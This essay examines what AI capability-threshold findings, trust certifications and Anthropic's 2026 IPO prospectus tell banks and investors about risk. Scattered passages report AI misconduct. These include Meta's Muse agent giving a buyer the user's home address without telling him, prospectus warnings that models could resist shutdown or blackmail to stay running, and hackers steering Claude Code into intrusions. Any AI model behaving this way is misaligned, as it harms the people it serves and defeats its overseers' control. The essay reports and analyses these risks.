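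### Why a threshold finding says little about ordinary use

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do for a determined attacker, usually with its safeguards removed, while a customer's error rate measures how often the model fails at a routine job with the safeguards on. The two can differ widely. OpenAI's Cyber Range test, for example, counted a scenario as solved if the model succeeded once in 16 tries. A model that succeeded in only 10% of independent attempts would solve a scenario about 81% of the time, since 1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.81. That might be good enough for an attacker, but a company that needed the right answer on the first try would get a wrong one 90% of the time.

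Data protection depends more on the lab's servers, staff and retention rules than on the model's abilities. It is mildly encouraging if a lab protects its model's weights well, because some of the same controls may protect customers' files. But a lab can do this and still keep customers' conversations for too long.

Everyday use can also cause harm far below a catastrophic threshold. The New Republic describes a report that Meta's Muse agent accepted a low offer for something its user was selling online and gave the buyer the user's home address without telling him. The user could not have foreseen this from a finding that Muse couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

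### A bank chooses a model

Suppose a European bank wants a model to draft replies to customers' complaints and help its security team find flaws in its payment software. The leading candidate has a precautionary designation for cybersecurity. The bank should expect four practical effects.

Refusals will mostly affect the security team, because its legitimate requests resemble an attacker's. The complaints team may hardly notice them. Suppose the bank tests the designated model and a rival without a designation on old complaints, then projects the results to 10,000 replies a month. The designated model refuses 200 and makes serious errors in 100, while the rival refuses 20 and makes serious errors in 250. If a refusal costs $5 of staff time and an error costs $80, failures cost $9,000 a month with the designated model and $20,100 with the rival. The designated model would be the better choice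 for complaints, although the security team might still need a different one.

A bank's security team could apply to a vetting programme that allows more sensitive work. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that its checks on customers vary by access channel. If the bank buys the model through a cloud provider, it should therefore ask whether it can get the same vetted access as a direct customer.

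**Monitoring** means that the lab's software screens the bank's requests, and lab staff may read the conversations it flags. A complaint letter can contain a customer's name, debts and medical history, so the bank needs to know who can read flagged text, in which country, and whether the lab will tell the bank when someone has read it.

A lab that monitors for attacks has to retain some data, because it can't investigate a slow attack, or one split into parts, without records. For a model with stricter safeguards, the lab may therefore refuse to offer the immediate deletion that a bank normally insists on, and it can lose business as a result. Mowshowitz lists "data retention issues" with Fable among the reasons Anthropic struggled against its rivals in the third quarter of 2026.

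**Continuity of access** is less certain for a model near a dangerous threshold, as Anthropic's customers found when they lost Fable 5 for about 18 days in June. Anthropic also tells investors that it might discover a capability only after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify" the model. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to have exit plans for technology services that support critical functions, and a second, already tested model would make such a plan realistic. If a bank has a 5% chance each year of losing access for 18 days, and each day costs $200,000, its expected loss is $180,000 a year. A backup that cut the interruption to two days would reduce the expected loss to $20,000, so the backup would be worth up to $160,000 a year.

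The bank would still face the cyber risk if it rejected the designated model, since criminals might use that model against it. It should base its decision to buy mainly on its own tests and the contract. The announcement is more useful to the people who defend the bank's systems, who can learn from it what attackers may soon be able to do.

### When certified sellers are worse

Customers without the staff to review safety disclosures may look for a certificate instead. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether two earlier certificates, the privacy seals sold by TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, deserved trust. Websites displayed these seals to reassure visitors. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices.

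Edelman compared lists of certified sites with data from SiteAdvisor, whose software examined websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a different email address and counted the junk mail each address received. It also installed the sites' downloads on isolated virtual computers and looked for spyware. Edelman's sample contained roughly half a million of the most visited sites.

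| | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy | Untrustworthy share of sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to be untrustworthy.

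BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its certified sites were slightly more likely to be trustworthy than uncertified ones, but there were only three bad sites, so the difference could be due to chance. Careful checking was also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

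A certificate is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sellers obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman found that about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. He suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could exploit until users learned not to rely on it. Among all TRUSTe members, the untrustworthy share rose from zero in 1998 to 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman applied each site's recent rating to earlier years, so this rise reflects changes in membership and can't show whether existing members became worse.

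TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was a monitoring tool, not an authority on privacy, and that it sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. It added that some of the sites Edelman had singled out had left its programme, and that a database error had put another on its list. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The best objection to the study is that TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict spyware or the number of emails a site could send, so a site could obey every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The study is therefore a less direct test of how well TRUSTe enforced its rules, but it is still a useful warning to customers, who tended to treat a narrow privacy seal as a sign of general honesty.

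### When AI certificates could fail the same way

Edelman's result would apply to AI if careless sellers could get a certificate easily and gained more from it than careful ones. An unknown start-up selling a medical chatbot gains much more from a certificate than a famous lab does, especially if the start-up expects to fail a hospital's own tests. The danger is greatest when a certifier relies on questionnaires, charges the applicant and rarely withdraws a certificate.

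The AIUC-1 standard for agents is closer to BBBOnLine's approach, because certification includes technical tests. By contrast, if nearly all large suppliers hold a SOC 2 report because their customers insist on one, buyers learn little from it about which supplier is best, though they can treat its absence as a bad sign. A lab issues a threshold announcement about its own model, so the announcement isn't a certificate. A start-up that advertises its product as "built on an ASL-3 model" is claiming credit for safeguards that may do nothing to prevent the product's own mistakes.

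A buyer can ask a certifier how many applicants fail, how many certificates it has withdrawn and whether it makes unannounced checks. TRUSTe's answers would have been discouraging, because it had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change its practices.

### Anthropic's prospectus and the liability behind it

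Investors get a registration statement, which has much heavier legal consequences than a system card. Anthropic filed its statement under the Securities Act of 1933 on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter results. Risk factors take up 93 of the original 335 pages, or about 28%. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with SpaceX, which devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors.

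The risks in Anthropic's IPO filing range from losing key staff to harming humanity. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights warnings that models could "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation, and that models which help build their successors could pass on hard-to-detect flaws. The page count is weak evidence of candour, however. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

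Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue if a registration statement contains a materially false statement or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't use that defence. The US law that protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits doesn't cover initial public offerings.

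Anthropic's offering eventually raised $93.5 billion at $83 a share, so it sold about 1.13 billion shares. If a false statement later took $10 off the price and every buyer in the offering could sue, damages could reach about $11 billion, or 11,000 times California's maximum fine for a single false safety statement.

In practice the total would be lower, because the law ignores any amount an investor paid above the offer price and a company can subtract losses that had other causes. Investors must also trace their shares to the registered offering. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. People who bought on the open market may therefore struggle to show whether their shares came from the offering or from employees.

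Liability on this scale makes a false statement expensive, but it also encourages companies to warn about every possible risk. A statement that something "may" happen is hard to prove false unless it has already happened. A federal appeals court let shareholders' suits against Alphabet and Facebook go ahead partly because the companies had described events that had already happened as mere possibilities. Anthropic avoided some of this danger by including real cases. NDTV Profit cites Anthropic's account of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who manipulated Claude Code to try to break into about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases.

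### One risk in two documents

Anthropic describes the misuse of its models for weapons in both its system cards and its prospectus. In the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it assesses both models against a threshold and admits that the judgement was less clear than before.

The prospectus is more general. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes its warning that people can misuse AI "to design biological weapons", which is followed by a reference to Anthropic's guardrails and trusted access programmes. NDTV Profit reports that the company can't guarantee it will correctly identify capabilities it should restrict, and that attackers may get around its classifiers or the company may disable them by accident. These passages contain no model name, test result or probability.

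The system card is the better guide to how dangerous a particular model is. The prospectus describes more bluntly how the safeguards could fail, and an investor can sue over it. But an investor who read only the prospectus could easily miss that Anthropic's latest judgement about novel weapons was close.

### Whether the filing plays down the danger

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. On the danger, he objects to how Anthropic describes the risks in its filing. He writes that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic mostly treats alignment as an ordinary problem. His complaint is compatible with press coverage that concentrated on blackmail and extinction, because journalists were mostly reporting which risks appear in the filing.

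In a widely quoted sentence from its filing, Anthropic writes that AI systems without enough safeguards pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if they are "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". The sentence is about AI systems in general and leaves out who would misuse them or allow them that autonomy. The filing is also much less specific than chief executive Amodei has been elsewhere. In September, according to Boston 25 News, he warned that AI-led swarms of agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet in six months to a year.

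Other parts of the filing weaken Mowshowitz's argument. The founders' letter at the front names loss of control as one of four main risks, along with misuse, authoritarian abuse and economic disruption. Anthropic often ends frightening passages by saying that the event could harm its business. Because a risk-factor section exists to describe harm to investors, this isn't good evidence that the company thinks the wider danger is small. Chakravorti instead responds to this limitation by proposing a second prospectus for risks to the public.

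Anthropic does disclose some commercial downsides of its principles. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic says it has lost revenue by refusing to allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic also warns that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Mowshowitz, however, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow development on its own. Amodei announced the six-week training delay less than two weeks after the shares began trading. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, people who bought in the offering had reason to expect Anthropic to sacrifice less than it soon did. That is good evidence for his second accusation, although it doesn't establish that the company had decided on the delay before it sold the shares.

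The filing therefore discloses the serious danger but understates how soon Anthropic's leaders expect it, and probably how much they will spend to reduce it.

### What became of the offering

Investors' valuations of Anthropic changed a great deal that autumn, mostly for financial reasons. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered their valuations to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November.

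Demand then recovered, and Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Five days later they closed at $81.91, below the offer price for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* gives investors' explanations, which included a wider fall in technology shares, doubts about spending on AI, the large number of new shares and how the banks had allocated them, but not safety.

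This doesn't prove that investors ignored the risk factors. Anthropic had been publishing similar warnings for years, so the price may already have reflected them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* points out that Facebook's shares also fell below their offer price within days, and that an early fall is a poor guide to long-term performance. Nor is the fall evidence that the prospectus was misleading.

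Share prices are also a poor measure of the worst risks. Mowshowitz observes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. Investors have no financial reason to pay less for a share because of that risk, since no other investment would be worth anything either. They do have a reason to pay less if they expect accidents that lead to lawsuits, new laws or lost customers, because they would survive to bear the loss.

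Shareholders who want a different safety policy can do little except sell their shares, because the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes through a special share and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors.

### Can the wording of a risk factor predict trouble?

Risk factors may reveal something about a company even when they look like routine legal text. In *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors*, Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013) found that companies whose warnings about computer security contained "risk-mitigation themes" were less likely to have a breach later reported in the media.

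Wang, Rees and Kannan (2009), an earlier version of the same paper, explains the method. The researchers found 62 listed companies with breaches reported between 1997 and 2008 and randomly chose 62 without any. The companies' annual reports contained 77 relevant risk factors, 43 from the breached companies and 34 from the others. Software sorted these passages into clusters by vocabulary, and a decision tree used the clusters to classify each company as breached or not.

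The classification was right about 77% of the time, compared with about 56% for guessing "breach" every time. Passages with action words such as "prevent" and "implement" usually came from companies without a reported breach, while passages that mostly named bad events, such as "disaster" and "interruption", usually came from companies with one. This is probably because companies that had taken precautions could describe them.

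The 77% would be misleading as a forecast, because the researchers chose a sample in which half the companies had been breached. In the main results, the method flagged 80% of the risk factors from breached companies and wrongly flagged 26% of the others. If only 20 of 1,000 companies have a breach next year, the method would flag 16 of them, but also about 254 of the other 980. Only about 6% of the flagged companies would have a breach. That is still roughly 11 times the rate among the companies it didn't flag, so the wording could help an investor decide where to look more closely.

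Investors seemed to care about the wording of security warnings only after a breach. When a breach became public, share prices fell about 3.9 percentage points more over three days for companies whose warnings had lacked action words than for companies whose warnings had included them. This estimate comes from only 26 cases.

The study covers older data breaches at ordinary companies, so it can't predict accidents at AI labs. Action words are also easy to copy once companies know investors look for them. But a lab that writes "we have implemented" in a prospectus is making a statement of fact, and it may have to pay investors if the statement is false. An investor should give more weight to that sentence if it names the safeguard, the models it covers and the date the lab switched it on.
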